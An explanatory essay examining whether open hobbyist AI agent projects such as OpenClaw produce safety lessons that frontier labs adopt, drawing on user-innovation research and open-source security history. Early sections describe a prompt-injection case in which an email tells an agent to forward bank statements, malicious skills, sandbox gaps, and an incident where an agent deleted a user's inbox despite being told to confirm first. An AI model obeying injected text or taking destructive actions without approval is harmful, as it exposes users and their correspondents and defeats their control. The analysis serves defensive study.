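# Do open hobbyist agent projects generate safety knowledge that frontier labs later absorb?

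## The projects, the labs and what would count as absorption

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions on a computer, such as running commands, editing files or sending mail. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among them), offer their own agents. Since 2023, people outside those companies have also built agents and published the code under open licences, often with few limits on what the agents may access. The best documented of these projects is OpenClaw, which Peter Steinberger, a developer in Vienna, released in November 2025.

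People who run loosely restricted agents on real mailboxes and machines will see failures, and some will work out how to prevent them. It is hard to establish whether the frontier labs then adopt those lessons, because the labs study many of the same failures themselves and the two groups now share money, code and staff.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a user types a request into a chat app: answer the emails that came in overnight. A language model alone can only produce text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it tools, memory and permissions and turns its text into actions. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Applied to the email request, the steps are these:

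1. The harness assembles a prompt. It contains standing instructions, a list of tools the model may ask for, some facts about the machine, any earlier conversation and, at the end, the user's request.
2. The model processes the prompt and returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "fetch the unread messages".
3. The harness executes the call and appends the result, here the text of the emails, to the prompt.
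4. The harness sends the longer prompt back to the model, which may ask for another tool, for instance to send a reply. The cycle repeats until the model stops asking for tools and writes a closing message to the user.

A single request can set off hundreds of tool calls, and the changes an agent makes along the way may matter more than its closing message. OpenClaw follows the same sequence, except that the request usually arrives through WhatsApp, Discord or a similar app. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* describes the steps as intake, context assembly, model inference and tool execution.

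Step 3 creates a risk because it puts emails written by other people in the same prompt as the user's request. If an email contains an instruction to find the user's bank statements and send them to the sender, and the model obeys, this is a prompt injection, in which the model treats text in the material it reads as an instruction from the user. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives almost exactly this example. Harnesses label the parts of a prompt by role so that the model can give the developer's instructions more weight than other text, and OpenAI trains its models to distinguish trusted instructions from untrusted ones. The company still called resistance to such attacks "a hard, open problem".

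A sandbox instead isolates the agent, restricting its access to files, programs and the network regardless of the model's output. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* describes an optional container in which the agent's commands and file operations run, by default with no network connection and no access to the agent's ordinary workspace. An injected command to upload the user's documents folder would then fail because it could reach neither the folder nor the network. But if the bank statements are attachments in the mailbox, an agent with a mail tool that works outside the container can still read and forward them, using only access that the user granted. Codex has a similar gap. Bolin notes that its sandbox covers only the command-line tool that comes with Codex, so tools the user adds from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

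The user might also install a skill, a folder containing a file of instructions and sometimes code, which teaches the agent a task such as sorting and answering this kind of mail. The agent loads only the skill's name and description at first, and reads the rest when a task seems to need it. An attacker who writes a malicious skill does not have to hide instructions in an email, because the user installs them with the skill. OpenClaw's *Skills* tells users to treat third-party skills as untrusted code. Anthropic, not the hobbyists, introduced the format in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* in October 2025, shortly before OpenClaw's release. That December, Anthropic made it an open standard, which OpenClaw follows.

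### From Auto-GPT to a foundation

The first wave of community agents came within weeks of OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023. Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer, published Auto-GPT, which took a goal from the user and had the model break it into steps, search the web and write files. It asked for approval before each step unless the user switched on a "continuous mode". Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist, published BabyAGI, a short script in which the model worked through its own list of tasks, adding to it and reordering it along the way. Both projects drew huge attention, but their agents were unreliable and tended to get stuck in loops or lose track of the goal. Both also ran on OpenAI's models, so community projects have depended on the labs from the start.

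OpenClaw began in the same spirit. In the blog post announcing its current name, Steinberger wrote that it had started as a weekend project called "WhatsApp Relay". He launched it in November 2025 as Clawd, a pun on Anthropic's model Claude, and Anthropic's lawyers objected. Steinberger wrote that they asked politely, but Drew, in *Why OpenClaw FKA Clawdbot Matters*, wrote of legal threats. The project became Moltbot and then OpenClaw within a few days at the end of January 2026. Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, reported that by 30 January it had over 114,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-hosting site GitHub.

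"Hobbyist" describes that period well enough, but it stopped fitting about two weeks later, in mid-February, when Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and would hand the project to an independent foundation (Willison, 2026). On his own site, steipete, he called OpenClaw his "playground project" and said he was making the move partly because a safe agent for ordinary people would need access to the newest models and research. OpenAI was already a sponsor by then.

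The OpenClaw Foundation is now a registered American non-profit. When it introduced itself in mid-2026, it named ten full-time staff, with the University of Michigan as its largest donor and OpenAI as another major one. The software company Red Hat became a sponsor in September (Watt, 2026, *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future*). Steinberger still makes the technical decisions, and he also leads a team inside OpenAI called Claw Labs. The scale of his own work has changed too. *OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger claims he spent $10 million in tokens* (Cawley, 2026) reported that he spent the $10 million in a single month (tokens are the units of text by which labs price the use of their models).

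Because of this history, the value of an OpenClaw incident as evidence depends on when it was reported. In January 2026, OpenClaw was a volunteer project with no formal tie to a lab. By August, it was a foundation that took a lab's money and whose lead developer was on that lab's payroll. A failure reported in August may be just as useful for safety as one reported in January, but it is weaker evidence about what hobbyists contribute.

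The projects and the labs also overlap in their technology. OpenClaw supports many models, but an early 2026 copy of its installation guide recommended Anthropic's Opus 4.6, partly because it resisted prompt injection better. According to the current OpenClaw documentation, users can also replace OpenClaw's own loop with a lab's harness, either OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code. Steinberger wrote in an April post on the OpenClaw blog that users who choose Codex inherit OpenAI's check on individual actions. So a lab may deserve some of the credit when an OpenClaw agent withstands an attack, and a lab often trained the model at fault when an attack succeeds. The labs' agents are also partly open. OpenAI publishes the code of the Codex harness, and anyone can read much of the discussion behind its design.

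### Three kinds of safety knowledge

"Safety knowledge" covers things that travel very differently. Krebs on Security (2026) reported on OpenClaw in March and supplies an example of each.

Software flaws are mistakes in the code around the model or in how people set it up. Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional penetration tester, found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels exposed to the internet, and a misconfigured one would give a stranger every password and key the agent used. Knowledge of such flaws is precise and easy to date because maintainers usually fix them in public. It is also specific to the project, so a lab whose product has no such control panel cannot use the fix, though it can learn to look for the same kind of mistake.

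A model may also behave in unwanted ways when the code works exactly as its developers intended. Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, told her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting her inbox anyway, and she had to run to the computer to stop it. A lab can use a report like this directly if the model is one of its own, but the lesson soon goes out of date because the next model may not make the same mistake. The example also doesn't fit neatly inside or outside the labs, since the agent was a community project but the person who publicised the failure works for a company that trains models.

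The remaining kind is containment, meaning technical limits on what an agent can reach or do. James Wilson, a technology editor quoted by Krebs on Security, would run such an agent only in a virtual machine on an isolated network with strict firewall rules. Techniques like these carry over best because they work with any model and need little change between harnesses. They are also the hardest to credit to anyone, because virtual machines and firewalls are much older than language models, and a lab that isolates its agents may have hired people who know ordinary computer security.

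One incident can reveal both a failure and a possible remedy. The loss of Yue's emails shows that a model may ignore an instruction to ask before acting. It also suggests having the harness block deletions until the user approves them. A lab might have known about the failure for years and still learn from the remedy, so we need to apply the tests for absorption to each separately.

### Four tests for absorption

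Absorption means that a lab uses a lesson that demonstrably came from outside it. A lab that adopts a sensible practice after a community project did has not necessarily absorbed anything.

A lab can only have absorbed a lesson that a hobbyist project had first. The skill format is therefore not an example of absorption, since Anthropic published it before OpenClaw existed. For most lessons, only public dates are available, and these favour people who work in the open, because a volunteer may post a discovery on GitHub within the hour while a lab may keep its own in an internal document for a year.

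Even where the outsider was clearly first, the lab could have found the same thing independently. OpenAI published its example of the email and the bank statements on 7 November 2025, the month of OpenClaw's release. If an OpenClaw user later lost documents that way, OpenAI would have confirmation of a known danger but would learn little about the basic mechanism. OpenAI has also written that, in testing its Atlas browser, it is "discovering novel attack strategies internally before they show up in the wild". This is the company's own account and concerns only prompt injection in one product, but it makes independent discovery the likelier explanation for simple attacks of that sort. That explanation is less convincing for failures that need months of accumulated memory, a real person's accounts or an odd combination of add-ons, because those conditions are hard to reproduce in a laboratory.

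The third test is what connects the outside lesson to the lab. A citation, shared code or a person who worked on both sides is strong evidence. Order in time is weak evidence, because a popular idea often occurs to several people at about the same time. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) reports that some of the Codex harness's methods came from bugs that users reported. This is a real link from outsiders to a lab, but the outsiders were users of the lab's own product, and the methods keep the prompt short and reduce the compute needed to process it. The case therefore shows that OpenAI acts on bug reports, but not that it learned about safety from a community project. Steinberger's move to OpenAI is a strong link of another kind, though it still has to be tied to a particular lesson.

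Finally, the lab must have changed something, such as a default setting, a training method, a feature or a written rule. Praise and sponsorship do not qualify. Neither does help that a lab gives to a community project, such as the security-scanning tool that OpenAI gave OpenClaw's maintainers.

Priority and change are the easier tests to pass because they are mostly matters of record, which anyone with patience can check. Independent discovery is a harder test because it requires judging what a lab would have done otherwise. A strong link helps most with that judgement. If a lab's engineers cite an outside report as the reason for a change, it matters much less that they might have discovered the same thing on their own.

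### Measuring the lag

Where a lesson did pass from a project to a lab, one can ask how long it took. The lag is the time from the lesson's first public appearance to the lab's first documented use of it:

lag = date of the lab's first documented use − date of first public appearance

In an invented example, a user of a community mail agent reports on 3 March that the agent read a calendar invitation containing hidden text and forwarded a tax return to a stranger. On 10 March the maintainers release a fix that makes the harness hold any attachment to an address the user has never written to until the user approves it. On 2 June a frontier lab adds the same rule to its own mail agent and links to the community fix in its release notes. The lag for the rule is 84 days. If those notes had also been the lab's first documented response to the hidden-text attack, the lag for that lesson would be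 91 days, counted from the user's report.

Suppose someone finds a paper from the same lab, dated 14 January, that describes the rule and its use in an internal test. The lag becomes minus 55 days, because the lab had the rule first, and the link in its release notes is a courtesy. If there is neither such a paper nor a link in the release notes, the lag is 84 days again, but the only evidence for absorption is that the project's rule came before the lab's.

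A lab may use a lesson for months before documenting it, which makes the measured lag too long. Private reporting makes it too short. Security researchers often warn a company before they publish, and OpenAI pays for some reports of prompt injection under its bug bounty programme. If a researcher reports an attack to a lab on 1 April, the lab announces a fix on 20 April and the researcher publishes on 1 May, the lag is minus 11 days, although the lab learned of the attack from the researcher. A negative lag therefore counts against absorption only if the lab received no private report before its announcement.

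## Why users often innovate before producers

A lag is positive only if an outsider learned the lesson first. Eric von Hippel, who studies innovation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has argued since the 1970s that users often innovate before producers. For most of the twentieth century, economists assumed that producers originate most new products. Von Hippel defines a user as a person or firm that expects to benefit from using a design, and a producer as one that expects to benefit from selling it. *Modeling a Paradigm Shift* (Baldwin and von Hippel, 2011) reviews studies in which users developed nearly all the most important innovations in oil refining and about 80% of those in scientific instruments.

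### Lead users

Most users do not innovate. *User community vs. producer innovation development efficiency* (Hienerth, von Hippel and Jensen, 2011) cites national surveys in which 6.1% of people in the UK, 5.2% in the US and 3.7% in Japan had created or modified a product for their own use. *Lead Users* (von Hippel, 1986) argued that companies in fast-changing fields should study an unusual minority of users, because most potential customers lack the experience to judge a very new product.

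*Predicting the Source of Innovation* (von Hippel, 1988) defines lead users as people who face a need months or years before most of the market does and who stand to gain a lot from meeting it. Early experience shows them what is missing, and the expected gain gives them a reason to build it. Ordinary users are a poor substitute because familiarity narrows what people think of. The chapter describes a 1942 experiment in which subjects learned a complicated way to measure out water with jars. When given problems with a simpler solution, 81% of them still used the complicated one, and nobody in the control group did.

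Urban and von Hippel (1986) tested the idea on software for designing printed circuit boards. Expert users told them that the important trend was towards packing more components onto each board, so they looked for firms that were ahead on density and badly needed better software. Their screening questionnaire got 136 replies from about 178 people. In the group they identified as lead users, 87% already used parts soldered directly to the board's surface, against 56% of the rest. They then turned the lead users' data into ideas for new products, which a representative sample of users strongly preferred. Because one screening question asked whether the firm had built its own software, concluding from this test that lead users innovate more would be circular. The preference of ordinary users is better evidence, since it shows that they shared the lead users' needs.

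Someone who gave an agent standing access to a mailbox, a calendar and a bank account in January 2026 meets the first condition for a lead user, provided that ordinary customers will one day want the same. The second condition is harder to meet. A person who tries OpenClaw for an evening on a spare laptop has little to lose, and therefore little reason to work on containment. Summer Yue, whose agent deleted her emails, had much more to lose. People inside the labs can be lead users too. An engineer who uses her employer's coding agent all day runs into new failures as a user, even though her employer is the producer. This weakens the inference that outsiders find failures first because users do.

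### Sticky information

A producer with a good laboratory can't simply anticipate what users will run into, in large part because information is costly to move. *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving* (von Hippel, 1994) defines the stickiness of a piece of information as the extra expenditure needed to transfer it to a given place in a form a given person can use. Information may be sticky because it is tacit (a swimmer can stay afloat without knowing how), because the recipient lacks the background to use it, which economists call absorptive capacity, or because there is too much of it. In 26 international technology transfers, with both sides cooperating, the cost of passing on know-how averaged 19% of total project cost and ranged from 2% to 59%.

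The quantity of information needed matters most for failures. Von Hippel describes a study of 27 breakdowns in machines that assembled circuit boards. The engineers who designed the machines worked in a laboratory two or three hours by car from the factory, and they made the trip about twice per problem on average and up to seven times. Each fact they needed from the factory was easy to move, but nobody could tell which facts mattered until they had started diagnosing the fault on site. To predict such breakdowns from the laboratory, the engineers would have had to bring almost the entire factory environment there.

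Information about an agent's failures is less sticky in one respect, because the harness can log every prompt and tool call, and a user can send the log to a developer in seconds. But a log of an agent answering email contains the email, which many people will not send to a stranger. The log also leaves out much of what the user knows, such as that a message went to an estranged relative, or that a deleted folder was the only copy. Labs can build artificial mailboxes and find the common faults without guessing every detail, but they are more likely to miss failures that depend on details nobody thought to include.

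Von Hippel also explains why producers sometimes choose to hand design work to users. If a company's technical knowledge is needed for a thousand different applications, while each customer's knowledge of its own application is needed only once, the company has a much stronger incentive than any customer to make its knowledge easy to transfer. Chip makers did this by building their manufacturing constraints into software that customers could use to design and simulate custom chips. A language model that can write code and call tools serves a similar purpose. The lab supplies the general capability, and the user fits it to a particular household or business. Community agents are therefore partly a product of the labs' own choices, which also leave users to discover many of the failures.

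### When each kind of innovator goes ahead

Baldwin and von Hippel express these ideas as conditions. An innovator goes ahead only if the expected value of a design, *v*, is greater than the cost of designing it, *d*, plus the cost of communicating with people outside the innovator's organisation, *c*. The value *v* is net of production costs and transaction costs (contracts, payments, protecting the design). For software, production is little more than copying.

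A single user does not need to communicate with anyone, so *c* drops out:

v > d

A producer has to learn what customers want and tell them about the product. It goes ahead if its revenue at the most profitable price, *p*, and the corresponding quantity, *Q*, exceeds both costs:

p × Q > d + c

An open group, whose members share the work and publish the results, has to satisfy two conditions. Each member builds a part that is worth its cost to that member alone. It then makes sense to share the part if the help expected in return is worth more than the trouble of communicating. If *r* is the probability that another member responds, *f* the fraction of the remaining work which that member can supply, and *w* the value of all the remaining work to the person deciding, the condition is:

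sum over the other members of (r × f × w) > c

Secondly, the total design cost must be lower than the total value that members place on their own parts. With *N* members this gives:

sum of d < N × average v

An invented example shows how the conditions interact. Ten safety checks for a mail agent, such as holding back attachments or blocking deletions, cost $500 each to design, or $5,000 in all. Each user values the check they need most at $600 and the other nine together at $900.

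At first there are three such users. Each builds one check, which costs $500 and is worth $600 to that user. Nobody builds the full set, because it costs $5,000 and is worth only $1,500 to each user. A producer could charge the three at most $4,500 in total, so it would lose money even if communication were free. Suppose each of the other two users has a one in three chance of responding to a shared check, and each response contributes a ninth of the remaining work, all of which would be worth $900 to the user who shared. The expected return from sharing is 2 × 1/3 × 1/9 × $900, or about $67. If writing up a check and answering questions takes $100 of someone's time, the three will keep their checks to themselves.

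With ten users, each contributing a different check, the expected return rises to 9 × 1/3 × 1/9 × $900 = $300, which makes sharing worthwhile. The group also meets the second condition, because $5,000 is less than 10 × $600. A producer could now take in up to $15,000, enough to cover the design and as much as $10,000 of market research and advertising. Individual users therefore innovate first in this example, and a group and a producer become possible as the number of users grows.

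People who do not use a product may also contribute to it if they value the reputation, learning or fun more than the time it takes. Jamieson O'Reilly, a penetration tester, found OpenClaw control panels open to the internet, and he could have done so without wanting an agent of his own. Such work is familiar in computer security, and it helps a project find more flaws than its users would have reason to look for themselves.

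The model assumes that people can estimate values and costs in advance. This is reasonable for a new product, since people usually know what they want it to do. It is less reasonable for safety, because the value of a check depends on a failure that the user may never have heard of. Until something goes wrong, many users will estimate *v* as close to zero.

### Instruments and kayaks

Riggs and von Hippel (1994), in *Incentives to Innovate and the Sources of Innovation*, examined 64 innovations in two types of instrument that analyse the surface chemistry of solids. Users tended to develop the innovations of high scientific importance, while manufacturers tended to develop those of high commercial importance. Users built the earliest instruments of both types and many of the improvements, and manufacturers began to innovate later, once they could foresee a market. The Wikipedia article *Eric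 von Hippel* reports that, across this research, users are most likely to create new functions, while producers mostly improve the performance, reliability and convenience of products whose function is already known.

Hienerth and colleagues studied more than fifty years of innovation in whitewater kayaking. They compiled a list of equipment innovations from magazines and had four experts correct it, which left 108 important ones. Users had developed 94 of these, or 87%. They also surveyed 201 kayakers who had innovated about how much time and money they spent, and interviewed managers at manufacturers about what the companies spent on development.

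| Period | Important innovations by users | Important innovations by producers |
|---|---|---|
| 1955–1973 | 50 | 0 |
| 1974–2000 | 30 | 10 |
| 1980–1990, a separate type of boat | 14 | 0 |
| 2000 onwards | 0 | 4 |

The paper is best known for its finding that users were about three times as efficient, but the case for this is a good deal weaker than the case that users innovated first. Counting failed attempts, users spent $3.9 million in time and materials per important innovation and producers $6.1 million. To reach a factor of three, the researchers added 25% to the producers' costs for overheads and took 35% off the users', because they attributed that share of users' motivation to enjoyment, learning and helping others. Both adjustments are defensible, but neither is a measurement of cost. In 1974–2000, the only period in which both sides produced important innovations, their unadjusted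 costs were about the same. Users also did more of their work early, when good ideas were easier to find.

Some of the individual innovations are more relevant to safety than the totals are. Kayakers added ropes to their boats to tow each other out of trouble. A rope that can't be released quickly is dangerous, so a quick-release mechanism followed. Manufacturers made existing ideas sturdier. Early kayaks were made of fibreglass, which kayakers could work with in a garage but which broke on rocks. From 1973, companies moulded the users' designs in tough plastic. In the 1980s, a small group of enthusiasts built boats that barely floated, to perform manoeuvres under water. These boats had to be fitted to each paddler's weight and were hard for less skilled people to handle safely. Around 2000, new designs made many of the same manoeuvres possible in a boat that floated better, was considerably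 safer and could be mass-produced.

The switch to plastic made boats very hard for users to modify, and a smaller proportion of them kept innovating. Champion kayakers had founded many of the manufacturers and brought their knowledge with them. Steinberger's move to OpenAI has precedents in this sport, which suggest that hiring can be an ordinary way for a user's knowledge to reach a producer.

### Why people share, and why much of it stays put

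In 2003, von Hippel and Georg von Krogh proposed the private-collective model to explain why people contribute to open projects when they could wait for someone else to do the work and use the result for free. In this model, contributors use their own time and money and give the result away because some of the rewards go only to those who take part. Programmers learn from writing the code, enjoy it, gain a reputation and end up with something that fits their own needs. Baldwin and von Hippel add that keeping a design secret costs money, and that others often improve a design once it is public. They also note that people share less when they compete. This applies more to labs than to hobbyists, since a lab that publishes a good defence also gives it to its rivals.

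The kayakers' answers fit the model. When asked to divide 100 points among their motives, they gave 61 to using the innovation themselves, 35 to enjoyment, learning and helping others, and only 1 to possible profit. More than 90% of their innovation activity was open. In his book *Free Innovation* (2017), von Hippel generalised from cases like this one. A free innovation is one that people develop in their unpaid time and do not protect, so anyone may take it without paying.

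But people may be free to copy an innovation and still not know it exists. Someone who has fixed a problem at home already has most of the benefit, and writing instructions, answering questions and supporting other people's equipment would help strangers who pay nothing for it. *Market failure in the diffusion of consumer-developed innovations* (2015), a study of consumers in Finland by De Jong, von Hippel and colleagues, found evidence that innovations spread less than their value to other people would justify because the innovators had little to gain from spreading them.

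This implies that the public record on agents will leave out many of the lessons users learn. A user who notices that an agent mishandles calendar invitations may disconnect the calendar and never report the problem. Sharing is easier for OpenClaw users than for most household inventors, since they already have accounts on GitHub or Discord and can post a report in minutes. But a usable report still takes effort, because the user has to reproduce the failure, remove private information and work out whether the model, the harness or a setting caused it.

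### The do-it-yourself artificial pancreas

In kayaking, users mostly risked their own safety. An artificial pancreas is a closer parallel to agents because it acts repeatedly on a person's behalf while the person sleeps. People with type 1 diabetes have to take insulin to control their blood sugar. Too little causes serious illness over time, and too much can cause seizures, unconsciousness or death within hours. The device reads a glucose sensor every few minutes, predicts how the level will change and adjusts an insulin pump.

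Dana Lewis, who has type 1 diabetes, began in 2013 by trying to make her glucose monitor's alarm loud enough to wake her. She and Scott Leibrand then built a system that also controlled her insulin pump, and in 2015 they published the design as OpenAPS. A similar project, Loop, put the controlling software on an iPhone. Early builders relied on older pumps with a security weakness that let outside devices send them commands. Hospital researchers had already been testing automated insulin delivery for years, but these patients had it working at home before the first commercial system won US approval in late 2016. They were clearly lead users, because their need was urgent and they were willing to work for months to sleep well.

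OpenAPS's designers assumed that sensors, radios and software would fail. The system adjusted insulin delivery with temporary rates that normally expired after half an hour, so a pump that lost contact with the controller returned to the user's usual rate. The software capped both the rate and the amount of extra insulin that could be active, and the pump enforced its own maximum. These limits resemble containment for an agent because they restrict the harm a bad decision can do.

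In May 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned patients against using diabetes devices it had not authorised, including home-built systems. It had received a report of a patient who used several such devices together and suffered an insulin overdose that needed medical treatment. The limits built into one component did not guarantee that it would be safe in a combination its designers had not tested.

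Better evidence of the benefits came in 2022, when Burnside and colleagues published *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes*, a randomised trial of 97 children and adults in New Zealand. One group used a system running the OpenAPS algorithm, and the other used a pump and sensor without automatic control. After 24 weeks, the first group's blood sugar was in the target range 14 percentage points more of the time than the second group's, or over three hours more a day. Neither group had an episode of severe low blood sugar. The trial is good evidence that the algorithm works, but a trial this small and short could easily have missed a rare failure like the one reported to the FDA.

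Tidepool, a non-profit organisation, turned Loop into a product that could pass regulatory review. The FDA cleared Tidepool Loop in January 2023, about six years after the community's app became available. The product grew out of the community's code, so the link between the two is as strong as such links get. After the invention worked, somebody still had to test and document the software to a medical standard and take responsibility for it afterwards, which few volunteers would do for their own benefit. Baldwin and von Hippel treat regulation as a cost that makes innovation less attractive to users, producers and open groups alike. In this case the cost was much higher for anyone with a product to sell than for patients who built devices for themselves, which helped the patients to move first.

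### What to expect from agents

If agents follow the same course, community users will be the first to find new uses and the failures that labs cannot easily reproduce. Once enough customers want the same thing, labs and other companies will have more incentive than users to make it reliable, because they can spread the cost of testing over all those customers. Many workarounds will never spread beyond the users who made them.

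This forecast could be wrong. If the dated record showed labs describing failures of long-running personal agents before any outsider did, sticky information would be a poor explanation for this field. The kayaking sequence also took decades, while companies selling agents already have the money and customers to enter within months, so users may have a new activity to themselves only very briefly.

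The comparison with kayakers and diabetics fails because an agent can harm people other than its user. A person who builds an artificial pancreas risks mainly their own body, which gives them a strong reason to include limits. An agent with access to a mailbox can also expose what other people wrote in confidence. Suppose a check costing $500 would save the user $100 in expected losses and the user's correspondents $900. The check is worth building because it prevents $1,000 of harm, but a user who considers only their own losses will leave it out. A producer that builds only what customers will pay for will leave it out too, because its revenue depends on the same $100. Liability, regulation or concern for its reputation could make a lab count the other $900, but a volunteer project is less exposed to all three.

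The argument that users are the first to know about a failure is also weaker when the harm falls on other people. Lewis could tell within hours that her system had given her the wrong dose. But when an agent forwards a friend's medical letter to a stranger, the friend may find out before the user does, and may not know that an agent was involved.

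## What open-source security history shows about finding and fixing flaws

If other people can inspect an agent's software, they may find failures that its user never notices. Open-source projects have allowed this kind of inspection for decades, and researchers have measured some of its effects on security. Publishing code could make flaws easier to find, quicker to fix and quicker to exploit. Each effect needs its own evidence, because a project might find its flaws sooner and still suffer more attacks.

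### Many eyes

Eric Raymond, a programmer, made the best-known case for openness after watching how Linus Torvalds ran the development of the Linux operating system. Torvalds released new versions constantly, occasionally more than one a day, and treated his users as fellow developers. In *Release Early, Release Often*, a chapter of *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, Raymond wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He meant that if enough people test a program and work on its code, someone will soon pin down almost any problem and the fix will be obvious to someone. Torvalds pointed out that the person who finds the problem is often not the one who fixes it, and that finding it is the bigger challenge.

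The argument depends on variety, because each additional user runs the program in a slightly different way and each additional developer brings different knowledge to it. People hunting for bugs can also work in parallel, since they have to communicate with a coordinator but hardly at all with one another.

Raymond's evidence was that Linux ran for months or years without crashing. That is decent evidence about ordinary bugs, which users notice because something goes wrong. But a security flaw may have no effect until somebody exploits it, so even a million users can run flawed code for years without noticing. Finding the flaw before then requires somebody to look for it deliberately.

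Reading an agent's code won't show how the model will respond to a particular email. People have to run the agent to find out, so Raymond's point about the variety of users applies whether or not the code is public.

### Testing the claim

By the early 2000s, some researchers doubted that finding security flaws did much good. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla could not rule out that people kept finding flaws in a given program at a constant rate for years. If so, the program had so many flaws that fixing the known ones hardly reduced the number left.

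*Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) studied security flaws in OpenBSD, an open-source operating system whose developers had long made security a priority. The study traced 140 flaws reported between May 1998 and November 2005 to the versions that introduced them, using the project's public history. It found that 87 were already in the code at the start of that period. Reports of these older flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, which suggests that they were running out.

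The stock of older flaws shrank slowly, though. Half of those found had survived for at least 2.6 years, and by a statistical estimate, about a third of all the older flaws were still undiscovered after seven and a half years. The project had already carried out an extensive security audit before the study started. Ozment and Schechter also had no measure of how many people were searching or how hard, so part of the decline in discoveries could reflect a loss of interest.

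In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD study to 2020 and added the web browser Firefox. Both programs became more secure with age, although newer code was not necessarily better than old. Flaws in Firefox lasted less time on average, perhaps because it had many more developers, several test versions and a mature bug-tracking system. Firefox also had almost ten times as many known flaws for its size as OpenBSD. The number of known flaws depends partly on how hard people have looked, so this doesn't settle which program was safer.

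The most direct test of numbers comes from bug bounties, in which an organisation pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, analysed 35 public programmes on the platform HackerOne. The number of flaws found in a programme, *B*, rose slightly faster than the number of researchers taking part, *h*:

B ∝ h^1.10

A programme with twice as many researchers would therefore find about 2.1 times as many flaws. The extra researchers may not account for all of that increase, since software with many flaws and generous rewards attracts more people.

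The results for individual researchers explain why having many of them might matter. The probability that a researcher found a *k*th flaw in the same programme fell as k^−1.85, while the researcher's total reward rose as k^1.40. The product, the expected payoff, falls as k^−0.45, so at the tenth flaw it is about 35% of what it was at the first. Maillart and colleagues infer that each researcher has a particular set of skills and soon runs out of flaws to find with them. Researchers did better by moving on, and older programmes received fewer reports when new ones opened. A newly famous agent project will probably get a similar burst of attention and lose much of it when the next one appears.

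The bounty study supports Raymond on the value of many searchers, but provides little evidence about open code. Twitter and Uber ran bounties for their own services, and a frontier lab can do the same without publishing its harness. Publishing code lets people search it without a company inviting or paying them, but this helps only if people actually search. In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) found that factors outside the software affected the rate of early flaw discoveries more than the software's quality did, in both open and closed programs.

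### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is an open-source library that encrypts traffic between computers. In March 2012 its developers released a version with a "heartbeat" function, which lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first sends a short message and states its length, and the second sends the message back. The code did not check that the stated length matched the actual message. An attacker could send almost nothing, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive the contents of the other computer's adjacent memory, possibly including passwords and the private keys that protected a website.

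Nobody reported the Heartbleed flaw for two years. Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues estimated in *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014) that 24–55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were vulnerable. Neel Mehta, who worked on security at Google, found the flaw on 21 March 2014, and the Finnish security company Codenomicon found it independently on 2 April. Professionals working for companies made both discoveries, although hobbyists had also been free to read the code.

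In a post carried by Zeus News, Steve Marquess, who handled the money for OpenSSL, wrote that a co-author of the heartbeat specification had written the flawed code and the OpenSSL team had reviewed it. Large companies and governments used OpenSSL, and academics had studied it closely, but none of them had reported the flaw. Marquess thought the real mystery was "why it hasn't happened more often". The project's foundation received about $2,000 a year in donations. It also sold consulting at $250 an hour, but about $100,000 of signed contracts were waiting because nobody qualified had time for them. Only one team member had no other job.

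Companies then paid for some of the work. The Linux Foundation (2014) set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative, which funded two full-time OpenSSL developers and an outside audit of the code. According to eWeek (2015), backers had committed about $5.5 million over three years to the initiative, which also supported other projects.

Walden (2020), in *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project*, counted 66 flaws reported in OpenSSL in the roughly sixteen years before Heartbleed and 110 in the five years after it. After Heartbleed, the code also became simpler and the number of changes per month tripled. Donations paid for two more developers, and at their first in-person meeting, team members drafted rules for releases, coding style and security. Walden concludes that a short list of known flaws may only mean that nobody has tried hard to find more. The same may be true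 of a small agent project that has never published a security advisory.

OpenSSL received money and attention at the same time, so their effects can't be separated using Walden's figures. Marquess's unfilled contracts suggest that small donations alone would not have been enough, because the project was short of people who knew the code. But because the code was open, dissatisfied users could copy it and start their own versions, as Google did with BoringSSL and the OpenBSD developers did with LibreSSL. A company can likewise take the parts it needs from an open agent project, or study the repairs, without waiting for the maintainers to agree.

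### Whom to tell, and when

Someone who finds a flaw has to decide whom to tell. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes the details at once, even if there is no fix. Users can then protect themselves, perhaps by switching off the affected feature, and the vendor comes under pressure to act, but attackers get the details too. Under private disclosure, the finder tells only the vendor, who can fix the flaw quietly or ignore it. Under coordinated disclosure, often called responsible disclosure, the finder tells the vendor privately and allows some time for a fix before publishing. Maillart and colleagues describe this practice as growing out of full disclosure, which hackers and open-source developers had used to force companies to acknowledge flaws.

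Coordination is hard when thousands of organisations depend on the same code. Google repaired its own servers on the day Mehta found Heartbleed and told the OpenSSL team eleven days later. In the meantime, CloudFlare, which carries traffic for many websites, received a private warning. OpenSSL's developers told several Linux distributors the day before they published, while Ubuntu, Cisco and Juniper learned of the flaw when the public did. Someone working only from public announcements would date Google's knowledge to 7 April, 17 days too late. Dating what a frontier lab knew about agents involves the same uncertainty.

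An open project also has trouble keeping a fix secret. Ozment and Schechter note that OpenBSD's developers usually added a fix to the public code before announcing the flaw. An attacker watching the changes could work backwards from the fix to the flaw.

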